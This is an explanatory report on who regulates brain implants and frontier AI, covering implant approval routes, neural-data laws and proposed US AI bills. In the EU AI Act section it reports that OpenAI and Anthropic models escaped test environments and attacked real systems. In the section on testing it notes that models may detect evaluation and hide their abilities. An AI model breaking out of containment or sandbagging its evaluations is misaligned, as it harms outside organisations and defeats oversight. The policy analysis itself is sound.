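# Who should regulate brain implants and advanced AI: proposals for a balanced, expert-led body by mid-century

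## What are brain implants and advanced AI, and why ask who governs them together?

A neural implant is an electronic device that a surgeon places in or on the brain to record its activity, stimulate it, or both. Many are brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which record or stimulate brain activity and link it to a computer. Other BCIs are worn as a cap or headset. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind the leading chatbots.

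Many people expect brain implants and advanced AI to change what a person can do and who holds power over whom, and the debates about who should regulate them have mostly been separate. Doctors, neuroscientists and human-rights lawyers have worried about implants, while computer scientists, companies and legislators have worried about AI, and each side has drawn up its own proposals. None of those proposals is an agreed plan for one body that would cover both, so any answer to whether a single, balanced, expert-led body could do so by about 2050 has to draw on both debates.

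### How an implant works

A BCI that controls something must record neural signals, decode them into the action the person wants, and then carry out that action through a device, according to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. For example, *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) followed a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease of the nerve cells that control voluntary movement. ALS has paralysed him and badly impaired his speech.

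Surgeons placed four small grids of 64 electrodes each in the part of his cortex that drives the muscles of speech. When he tries to talk, neurons near the electrodes fire, and a wired connection through the skin carries the signal to computers on a cart. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates how likely he is to be attempting each sound of English. A language model then picks the most probable string of words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. The words appear on a screen as he tries to speak, and a synthetic voice that resembles his own from before the illness can read out the finished sentence. Separate decoders turn imagined movements of his right hand into cursor movements and clicks. Brain signals shift slowly, so the software keeps recalibrating itself in the background.

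Over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present. He averaged 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job. Card and colleagues report that more than 99% of words were right in tests where he repeated sentences from a screen. In his own conversation, by his own strict marking, 53% of sentences were exactly right straight away, he fixed another 13% himself, and 26% were mostly right. For the first nine months a research assistant had to oversee each session, and he averaged 3.7 hours a day on two to four days a week. Then a change to the trial's official permission let his carers connect the equipment, and the average rose to 9.5 hours, which gives some idea of how much a regulator's decision can matter to the person with the implant.

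Electrode placement greatly affects signal quality and surgical risk. Electrodes inside the cortex get the sharpest signal but carry the risks of surgery in brain tissue. Those on the brain's surface or inside a blood vessel record less detail but require less invasive surgery. Sensors outside the skull require no surgery but pick up weaker signals and more noise, according to the Council of the European Union's research paper *From vision to reality* (2024).

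All of this is reading, in which information travels from the brain to the machine. An implant can also write, by passing small currents into brain tissue to change how neurons behave. Doctors have done this for at least thirty years with deep brain stimulation, which treats Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders. Writing can also convey information, as when current in the touch area of the cortex makes a person feel something on the skin. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) describes five people who received more than 170 million such pulses over two to ten years. Researchers logged 53 sensations that lingered after the current stopped. Most lasted under ten seconds, the longest about nine and a half minutes, and none hurt. The sessions were intermittent and closely supervised, so they cannot show what all-day stimulation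 would do.

Newer systems both read brain activity and stimulate the brain. In adaptive deep brain stimulation, software monitors a pattern of activity associated with the symptoms and adjusts the current in response. If a system misreads a word, the person can see the error on a screen and correct it, but a wrong pulse acts on the person directly. The essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate* gives the example of a stimulator that misjudges someone's state and worsens their mood or movement.

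### Who has implants, and what for

The number of people with brain implants depends on what one counts. Xing and colleagues cite a review of long-term trials between 1998 and 2023 that found 67 participants, and another, with looser criteria, that found 214. BCI Intel's *How Many People Have Brain Implants?*, a page on a website that tracks the industry, estimates that about 100 people had research brain-computer interfaces in March 2026, and that the total exceeds 200,000 when stimulators that treat illness are included. These figures are rough, but the gap is too wide to be explained by counting errors. Implants that stimulate the brain are now ordinary medicine, while those that record brain activity are still rare.

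Neuralink, founded by Elon Musk in 2016, is the best known of the firms working on reading brain signals. A surgeon removes a circle of skull, and a robot sews fine threads lined with electrodes into the motor cortex, the region that controls movement. Vance's *The Merge* tells the story of the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in a 2016 accident and received the implant in January 2024. Participants imagine a movement, and software turns it into a command. Tom's Hardware's *Neuralink trial participant ditches mouth stick to play GTA 6* describes one participant who presses a controller button in a video game by thinking of tapping a ring finger.

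Neuralink had 12 people with implants in September 2025 and 21 participants at the end of January 2026, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*. In November 2026 the company put the figure at more than 30, when it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start LINK, a "pivotal" trial, meaning a late-stage study whose results can support an application to sell the device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant is still experimental and does not cure paralysis or restore movement, sensation or natural speech. Growth has been quick but far short of Musk's July 2024 forecast of about a thousand recipients by 2026.

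China's NEO implant, from the Shanghai company Neuracle, has a narrower use. Eight sensors on the dura mater, the brain's outer covering, detect brain activity when a patient thinks of moving a hand, and the system then moves a robotic glove on that hand. *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (China Daily, 2026) reports that 32 people tried it before regulators approved it for sale in March 2026, and that in July a patient in Shanghai was the first to receive it commercially. *China approves NEO commercial brain implant before Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (Arora, 2026) describes a trial patient, Dong Hui, who could hold a pen and write his name again after nearly a year. He had also spent months in rehabilitation, so his case alone cannot show how much of the gain came from the device.

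Neither company offers its implant to healthy people. Using a device to take someone beyond the normal human range, rather than to treat an illness or injury, is called augmentation, and there is already a hint of it in the medical results. Able-bodied people using a mouse send a computer about 8 to 10 bits of information a second on average, and one Neuralink participant passed 10 in his first week, according to company figures collected in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*.

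### Frontier AI, and where it meets the implant

Frontier AI is software that runs in large data centres and can be used by almost anyone with an internet connection. At the end of 2026 the strongest models hold conversations, write and test computer programs, and work as agents, carrying out a long series of steps towards a goal with little supervision. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical results that people had tried and failed to prove for decades. They also do a growing share of the research used to develop their successors. More than a billion people use AI in some form. The methods for making these models behave as their developers intend, and for noticing when they do not, remain imperfect.

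Brain implants already use AI in the decoder, the software that interprets brain signals. These signals are messy and differ from person to person, and machine learning has made them usable at conversational speed. The newest version of the speech decoder that Card and colleagues built is a transformer, the type of neural network used in large language models. Systems in which AI models interpret or influence brain activity are sometimes called neuro-AI.

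The AI language model adds fluency, but *From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between that fluency and faithfulness to what the electrodes recorded. The model favours likely sentences, even when they aren't what the person meant. One sentence on the ALS patient's screen included the words "i want to get access to the premium waters for the anna doll". He marked it incorrect, and a listener would have noticed the error anyway. A sensible sentence that he had not meant to say would be harder to catch.

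An implant could also give an AI system a direct channel to a person. Some people in Silicon Valley talk of "the Merge", the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one, and Vance presents Arbaugh as its beginning. But Arbaugh's implant only lets him operate a computer by thought. Dhawan (2026) writes in *China's First Commercial Brain Implant Shows Why Neurotechnology Needs Governance* that clinical BCIs in general do specific tasks and cannot read thoughts in the science-fiction sense.

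Parts of the idea do exist, though. A Stanford team has decoded inner speech, the words people think without trying to say them, and designed the system to start only when the participant silently thinks the phrase "chitty chitty bang bang". Neuralink hopes to send camera images straight to the visual cortex of blind people, although it has so far published results only from monkeys. Researchers are also interested in stimulators that respond to a patient's brain state in depression and chronic pain. A capable AI model controlling such a stimulator could infer the patient's mood and adjust the current all day. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* asks who would then control the resulting behaviour.

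### Why consider them together

Brain implants and advanced AI are alike in three ways that support discussing them together, though none of these similarities is exact. One is that mistakes are hard to undo. Removing an implant requires another operation, and Xing and colleagues note that parts of it may stay behind. People also come to depend on the device. A woman in Utrecht used one at home for almost seven years, and for more than three of those years it was her only way to start a conversation. She stopped using it seven and a half years after the operation because control had become unreliable, though nobody found a technical fault. AI is hard to take back because once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can keep a copy, and the company cannot recall every copy.

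A small number of organisations hold the knowledge behind both technologies. Frontier AI is concentrated in a handful of companies, which publish little about how they train their best models. Implant research is more open. Card and colleagues, for example, work at universities and hospitals and published their work in a medical journal. But firms could gain exclusive control of neural data, the recordings of brain or nerve activity and whatever anyone infers from them. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* raises the prospect that large datasets from early users will become valuable private property. Consent procedures do little to prevent this because, as Dhawan observes, one signature at the time of surgery typically covers treatment, research and the training of commercial AI.

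The most far-reaching claims are about power, which is also where the evidence on implants is thinnest. Whoever controls a frontier model controls a great deal of cheap skilled labour. Control of an implant's software could in principle give access to someone's mental states, or influence over them, and the essay raises the possibility of employers, insurers and governments pressing people into neural monitoring in the name of safety or productivity. The Council of the European Union's paper describes American military research on steering drones and cyber-defence systems through BCIs that need little or no surgery. But at most a few hundred patients have reading implants today, nearly all of them severely paralysed, and controlling the software that moves their cursors gives very little power over anyone else.

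The two differ most clearly in how they spread. An implant reaches one person at a time, after screening, consent and an operation, and the hospital has a record of everyone who might be harmed. A new AI model can be copied for almost nothing and reach millions of people within days, and people who never chose to use it may be harmed by what others do with it.

That contrast weakens after the operation, because the decoder is software. A few weeks after Arbaugh's surgery, some of the threads pulled back out of his brain, and Neuralink's engineers restored his control of the cursor by changing their algorithms, without reopening his skull. If thousands of people had implants, one update could alter every implant of the same model in an afternoon, and an intruder who broke into the wireless link could steal neural data or change the stimulation. An implant starts as a surgical device but then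 becomes more like an AI product. That is a good reason to discuss implants and AI together, even for someone who doubts that one body should cover both.

### Five terms

A regulator is a public body with legal power to set rules for an activity, check that people follow them, and act against those who do not. For example, a food inspectorate can close a dirty restaurant kitchen. A regulator's strongest tool is often licensing, which forbids a product or activity until the regulator approves it, just as people may not drive alone until they pass a driving test. Implants such as NEO go through licensing before sale. Dhawan notes that officials decide only whether the device is safe and effective for its medical purpose, and do not consider who controls the neural data afterwards.

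Soft law consists of standards that states or firms are encouraged, but not legally required, to follow. For example, the World Health Organization's code on marketing baby formula binds companies only in countries that write it into law. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has taken a similar approach to neurotechnology, recommending standards, corporate governance and international coordination while fuller laws develop.

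Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to favor the interests of those it regulates, or of another narrow group, over the public's. For example, a town taxi board whose members all own cabs might reject every new driver, claiming the streets are full, to protect their own business.

Democratic accountability is the public's ability, directly or through representatives, to learn what a governing body does, demand reasons, and change its course or its members. Parents exercise it when they read the minutes of an elected school board, question its members at a meeting, and vote them out. It gets harder when the body oversees the safety of electrodes or the hazards of an AI model, because few members of the public can judge whether the reasons it gives are good.

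## Who regulates brain implants and AI today?

A company needs official permission before it first puts a new kind of electrode into a patient's brain, but it can train, test and release a frontier AI model in the United States or the European Union without anyone's approval. AI regulators there act mostly after release. Different agencies regulate the two technologies, and the legislators who wrote the rules for one seldom had the other in mind.

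### How an implant reaches patients

The FDA starts regulating an implant before the first operation. *The Brain-Computer Interface Race Is On* (Hethcoat, 2026) describes the steps as laboratory and animal studies, an investigational device exemption, clinical trials, and then a launch. The exemption, which Neuralink received in 2023, is the FDA's permission to use an unapproved device in people. Silverman points out that even success in Neuralink's new pivotal trial would not automatically let the company sell the implant.

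The FDA rules on even small details of a trial. Paradromics, a Texas company, is testing an implant called Connexus. In August 2026, the FDA let participants connect their own laptops, tablets and phones to the implant through a company system called Convey, according to *FDA expands device compatibility for Paradromics' brain-computer interface* (Shryock, 2026). Previously, each device needed a separate sign-off from the agency.

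A company that wants to sell a medical device in the United States has three main routes. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the company to show that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route. Under the 510(k) route, the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. An implant meant to stay in the brain for years would normally need premarket approval.

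The FDA also gives some companies Breakthrough designation for devices that treat life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. Dhawan stresses that the designation does not change the standard of evidence. The company gets priority review, dedicated senior reviewers and frequent meetings with FDA staff, so a small team can learn that its trial design is flawed months before it would have learned this from a rejection. In April 2026 the FDA gave the designation to CorTec for an implant that reads and stimulates the brain to help stroke patients recover movement.

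The FDA has less control over a device after approving it. American doctors may generally use an approved device for a purpose the agency never reviewed, so a surgeon could in principle offer a medical implant to a healthy person who wanted augmentation, though the company could not advertise it for that use.

China's National Medical Products Administration has a fast procedure for innovative devices, which Dhawan credits for NEO's quick arrival on the market. An applicant must hold a Chinese patent on the device's core mechanism and show that its main working principle is new to China. Eligible devices get priority in testing and evaluation. In 2024, approvals by this route took 180 days on average, about half the standard time, while the nearest American equivalent would average just over 300 days at best. These averages cover many kinds of innovative devices, so they are a weak guide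 to how long approval of a brain implant takes.

The billing code came within 48 hours of NEO's approval because the categories for brain-computer interfaces had been defined a year earlier. In China, a separate agency, the National Healthcare Security Administration, sets prices for types of technology and procedure rather than for named products. It defines those types with the help of experts, so after NEO's approval it only had to assign the device to an existing category. Hospitals rarely adopt a device that nobody will pay for. The United States has since announced a scheme called RAPID, which is meant to align FDA decisions with coverage by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people.

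China is also writing technical standards for BCIs. ChinaTechNews' *China Is Quietly Building The Ultimate Rulebook For Brain Implants* (2026) describes the third standard, which takes effect in September 2027 and covers how developers of AI systems collect, label, store and give access to brain recordings. Its stated purpose is to keep the datasets consistent in quality, not to settle who controls a patient's recordings.

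The European Union has no single agency like the FDA for devices. National authorities oversee trials. To sell an implant, a company applies to a notified body, an organisation (often a private firm) that a national government has authorised to check devices. A certificate from that body lets the company sell the implant across the EU. Private experts under public supervision therefore already do much of the licensing of European implants, and some people now propose the same arrangement for AI.

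EU device law also covers a fixed list of products with no medical purpose. For the brain, the list includes equipment that stimulates it with currents or magnetic fields from outside the skull, but not headsets that only record. *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity* (Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino, 2024) is therefore only partly right to conclude from this law that a consumer brain headset would face stricter control in Europe than in Chile. A recording implant for healthy people, if anyone made one, would also fit the list poorly.

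### Who looks after neural data

Hethcoat writes that BCIs are "medical devices, full stop". That is true of the implants now in trials, but regulators usually decide whether a product is a medical device by its maker's intended use. According to CBS News' *What's the age of your brain?*, dozens of brain-reading and brain-stimulating gadgets are sold online, including headphones that estimate the wearer's brain age. The FDA generally leaves low-risk products alone if their makers promise only general wellness benefits, such as better focus or relaxation.

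Chile has gone further than any other country in trying to protect the data such devices collect. In 2021 it amended its constitution to require that the law specially protect brain activity and the information derived from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had helped to start the reform, then tested the new protection by buying an Insight headset from Emotiv, an American company, and using it with a free licence. According to the case summary in SCJN's *Girardi/Emotiv Inc* (2025), the free licence did not let him export his own recordings, which Emotiv kept in its cloud. He also complained that the company kept brain data for scientific and historical research after customers closed their accounts.

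Emotiv replied that Girardi had accepted its terms, that users could withdraw consent, and that its research data were anonymous. On 9 August 2023 the Supreme Court ruled in his favor. It ordered the company to delete everything it had stored from his use of the headset, and told Chile's public health institute and customs service to make sure the product complied with the law.

In 2024 the health institute concluded that the headset was not a medical device and lay outside its ordinary powers, because Emotiv sold it for research and personal use, not to diagnose or treat anyone. Chile therefore had a constitutional right and a court that enforced it, but no regulator to check similar headsets before they went on sale. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* adds that the ruling dealt most clearly with stored recordings and left open what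 should happen to the scores and profiles that software produces from them. A bill to fill in the details has passed the Senate, and a committee of the lower house was still hearing experts on it in April 2026, though Zhukoff (2026), in *Chile’s 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment*, treats it as stalled.

People disagree about whether Chile needed the amendment. Some commentators think ordinary privacy law could have supported much of the judgment. In Europe, Miguel Ángel Elizalde, a law researcher quoted in UOC's *Neurotechnologies and their growing links to AI pose a challenge* (2026), similarly argues that existing rights to privacy, integrity and freedom of thought are enough if courts interpret them with the new technology in mind. But Colarocco, in *Europe's AI Rulebook Leaves the Mind Exposed*, argues that EU data protection law keeps its strongest safeguards for listed categories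 of data, and that a psychological profile inferred from someone's online behaviour can fall outside those categories. Neural data are not a listed category either, though Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues think they could often count as health or biometric data.

Both sides are arguing about which rights people have, but the Emotiv case suggests that the lack of someone whose job is to check these products is a more pressing problem. Girardi won because he knew the law, bought the headset to examine it, and went to court, but most buyers will do none of these things.

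In the United States, the rules on neural data depend on where the customer lives. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* counted five state laws in two years: Colorado's and California's in 2024, Connecticut's and Montana's in 2025, and Vermont's in 2026. Delaware's governor signed a sixth on 2 September 2026, according to State of Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026).

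State laws on neural data differ in what they protect. Colorado's covers neural data that a company uses, or means to use, "for identification purposes", according to Mondaq's *You Read My Mind*. A firm that estimated customers' moods from their brain signals without trying to identify them might fall outside it. Montana requires express consent for collection, marketing and research, but Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) notes that its law excludes information drawn from the physical after-effects of nerve activity. Delaware, by contrast, treats some inferences as sensitive data in their own right. From January 2027, companies there will need consent to process neural data, and CoastTV's *Meyer signs two bills expanding data privacy protections in Delaware* reports that businesses selling sensitive data must keep a record of each customer's consent for five years.

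Enforcement falls mainly to state attorneys general, who also enforce their states' other consumer laws. Cooley (2026) found that most of the neural data bills before state legislatures that year relied on them, and that only a few would let the affected person sue.

Federal law covers less. The health privacy law HIPAA protects brain recordings that a hospital makes, but Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) explains that most consumer neurotechnology operates outside healthcare and so outside HIPAA. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue a company for unfair or deceptive use of neural data. However, Antonopoulos writes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the FTC has to argue case by case and cannot regulate medical devices, which belong to the FDA. The FDA can therefore be responsible for an implant's electrodes while the FTC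 is responsible for some of what its maker does with the recordings.

Three Democratic senators introduced the MIND Act in September 2025 to address neural data nationally. The bill would direct the FTC to study neural data, consult other agencies and outside groups, and report within a year, but it would not regulate anyone. According to Deheap's *Proposed AI and cybersecurity legislation*, the bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2026 and had no Republican sponsors. There is no sign that it has moved since.

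Some employers already use brain sensors, which workers may not be free to refuse. *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (Johnson, 2026) gives the examples of SmartCap, a headband that monitors fatigue, and a Chinese power company. From January 2027 a new California law, AB 1883, will ban employers from using AI-powered surveillance tools to collect workers' neural data or infer their emotions. Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026) reports penalties of up to $500 per violation and an exception for tools that ensure safety. The law does not define "ensure safety", and National Law Review's *California Legislature Takes Aim at AI-Powered Mind Reading, But Questions Remain* suggests that a tool for detecting tired drivers might qualify. If so, brain sensors that monitor fatigue may stay legal.

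### Frontier AI: powers that come after release

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator more power over frontier AI than any American law does. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce the risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office does this work, with advice from a panel of independent scientists that includes the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The Act is not a licensing system, because developers do not need approval before releasing a model.

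The Act also has rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or running a safety-critical part of a product. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover. The decoder in a brain implant would most likely fall into the second group. Some of the Act's bans already apply, including those on AI that manipulates people by subliminal techniques and AI that reads emotions at work.

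Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic have given the Commission its first serious test. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated cybersecurity test, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reported three cases in which its Claude model attacked real organisations. Its testing partner had misconfigured an exercise meant to run in a simulation, so the model had internet access. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that Claude got in by fairly simple means, such as exploiting weak passwords.

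The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, called a meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October, and the AI Office wrote to both firms on the panel's advice. The Commission has sent each firm two requests for information and received their replies on 24 November. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings as early as December, though the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. There is therefore no formal investigation yet, although some October headlines announced one.

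The companies may have a good legal defence. The Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and these models were being tested when they escaped. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the escapes show a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission loses, it will have power over an AI model only from the day of release, whereas regulators control implants most tightly during testing.

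No US government body has comparable powers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, evaluates models and develops voluntary guidelines. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has never formally authorised it, so a later administration could easily close it or rename it again. A White House order in June 2026 asked developers for early access to their models, but it did not require them to get a licence, and the center cannot block a release.

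Some states have passed their own AI laws. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. These laws require disclosure, but a company that discloses an alarming risk can still release the model. The laws may not last, because the draft federal bill that FedScoop describes would stop states from regulating how companies develop frontier models.

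China comes closer to licensing. Companies must file generative AI services with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. A good deal of the assessment concerns political content, which shows that a licensing system reflects the priorities of whoever runs it.

The table sets out who holds which power at the end of 2026.

| Product or use | Who can stop it before sale or release | Who can act after harm | Main gap |
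|---|---|---|---|
| Implant, United States | FDA | FDA; the FTC for deceptive data practices | Reuse of neural data, including to train AI |
| Implant, China | National Medical Products Administration | The same agency | Device approval does not settle who controls neural data |
| Implant, EU | National authorities for trials; notified bodies for sale | National device and data protection authorities | Recording implants for healthy people |
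| Consumer headset, United States | Usually nobody, if sold for wellness | FTC; attorneys general in the states with neural data laws | Any check before sale; specific neural data rules in the other 44 states |
| Consumer headset, Chile | No clear regulator | Courts, if a user sues | Scores and profiles inferred from brain signals |
| Brain sensors at work | Usually nobody | California's Labor Commissioner from January 2027; EU authorities if the tool reads emotions | Sensors justified as safety tools; most other US workplaces |
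| Frontier AI, EU | Nobody | European Commission | Models still in testing, where the law is disputed |
| Frontier AI, United States | Nobody | State authorities in California, and in New York once its law applies, for failures to plan or report | Power to block a dangerous model |

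## What national regulators have been proposed for AI?

No American official can stop a company from releasing a dangerous AI model. Three bills in Congress would change that to very different degrees. The oldest idea behind them is that AI needs a regulator like the FDA.

### An FDA for AI

The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an "FDA for algorithms" in 2016. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led the hearing, published an outline for a licensing body a few months later.

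The main attraction of the FDA model is that a manufacturer has to make the case for a new drug before selling it, and the agency does not have to show that the drug is dangerous. AI developers, by contrast, mostly decide for themselves how much risk to accept. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, told reporters that this "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

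The FDA's evidence is harder to copy. A late-stage drug trial has a narrow scope. Researchers choose a disease, a dose and a type of patient, and decide in advance what to measure, such as heart attacks within two years. They then randomly assign patients to the new drug or a comparison treatment, so a clear difference between the groups is most likely due to the drug.

In a study published in January 2024, OpenAI gave 100 biologists and biology students tasks related to making a biological weapon. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use GPT-4. The people with GPT-4 scored slightly higher, but the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The study measured written answers because no ethical trial could measure whether people went on to make a weapon.

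Unlike a drug, a general-purpose model is not designed for one specific use, so there is no single outcome to measure. Nearly everything people do with a chatbot would count as "off-label" use, which the FDA does not review. A drug's side effects fall on the patient who takes it, but someone who uses a model to plan a cyberattack hurts strangers. That person will also keep rewording the request until it gets past the safeguards, while patients in a drug trial do not try to make the drug cause harm.

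Testing can also miss rare failures. Suppose testers make 3,000 independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model, and it refuses every time. By a standard statistical rule (divide three by the number of attempts), they can be 95% confident that it would give dangerous help in less than about one in 1,000 attempts. If a service handles 100 million requests a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous, that could still mean ten dangerous answers a day. A drug trial with 3,000 patients would also probably miss a side effect that affects one person in 100,000, but that side effect injures one patient at a time, while one good answer about a pathogen could help to injure thousands.

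A pill is also the same in the trial and in the pharmacy, whereas developers keep adjusting an AI model after release and connecting it to new tools. A model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and behave differently. The FDA analogy therefore supports making developers prove their case before release, but it gives little guidance on what that proof would look like.

### A Department of AI

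The bill closest to the FDA model is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced on 23 September 2026. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that it covers systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations (single calculations by a computer). Legislators use this count as a rough stand-in for capability because a developer knows it before anyone tests the model. The other two bills start at 10²⁶, so this one would reach models trained with a tenth of the computing power.

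The bill would immediately pause work on such systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before release. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a system taken off the internet, modified or disabled.

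The department could never approve artificial superintelligence, which the bill permanently bans. Roll Call reports that the bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Individuals who break the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their permission to operate.

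With penalties like these, the definitions matter a lot, and the sponsors have already changed one. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, defined superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human abilities across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Some chatbots already on sale arguably meet that test. The later version, described in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed human performance across most domains or are capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The ban on deception still looks loosely worded, since it could cover a model that bluffs well at poker.

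The department would be a cabinet-level agency, so the president would nominate its head and the Senate would confirm the choice. A board of AI experts would advise the department but would not make its decisions. President Trump, who said that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", could therefore nominate the first official responsible for banning it. The rule for ending the pause would also give a president a lot of leverage, because one who wanted to stop AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and one who disliked the ban could quickly fill the department with people willing to write weak rules.

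Several employees of AI companies support the bill. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Daniel Castro, who heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" in ITIF (2026), arguing that better models could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. The bill would mostly delay benefits from future models, because it would not automatically remove today's chatbots. The size of that loss depends on how long the pause lasts, and the bill sets no fixed end.

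### Tests that nobody can fail

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by U.S. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, is much weaker than the licensing outline they published in 2023. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. A developer that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

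Officials would run classified tests, some with teams imitating skilled attackers, and give the developer a formal report. But the bill sets no standard that a model must meet, so a developer could release a model right after learning from the report that it had hidden its abilities from the testers.

The programme is also meant to collect data on the risk of "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. A laboratory test can show whether a model helps someone write malicious code, but it is hard to see how one could predict the model's effect on wages.

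The sponsors want the government to gather evidence before it regulates. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary of energy would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including any licensing rules. The programme would also draw up options for dealing with superintelligence, which could include nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

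*Review* (2025), a commentary from Chemical Facility Security News, calls the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly become active regulation. This concern has some merit because the bill sets no deadline for finishing a test, so officials could delay a release by asking for more material. The developer would then have no formal refusal to appeal.

### Private inspectors with a government licence

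The third design addresses the worry that a government cannot hire enough people who understand frontier AI, or rewrite its rules fast enough. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed it in 2019 under the name "regulatory markets". The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum level of risk. Private bodies licensed by the government compete to check whether companies achieve it, and the government can revoke their licences. Competition should reward bodies that find better or cheaper tests, as long as the government can tell good checking from bad.

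The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would put this idea into law. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license independent verification organisations, private bodies that check whether AI developers meet safety requirements. Fathom (2026), a group that promotes such independent checks, called the bill the first federal blueprint for them.

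The duties grow with the size of the company. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on its risks by the day of release, and must tell the government about serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years must also register, publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Only companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period must hire a verification organisation.

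The verifier does more than an auditor, because it judges whether the safety plan is good enough. It must report at least every six months. The company has two weeks to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier then has a week to give an opinion on whether the fixes are adequate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This resembles how the FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its side effects, but without clinical trial data.

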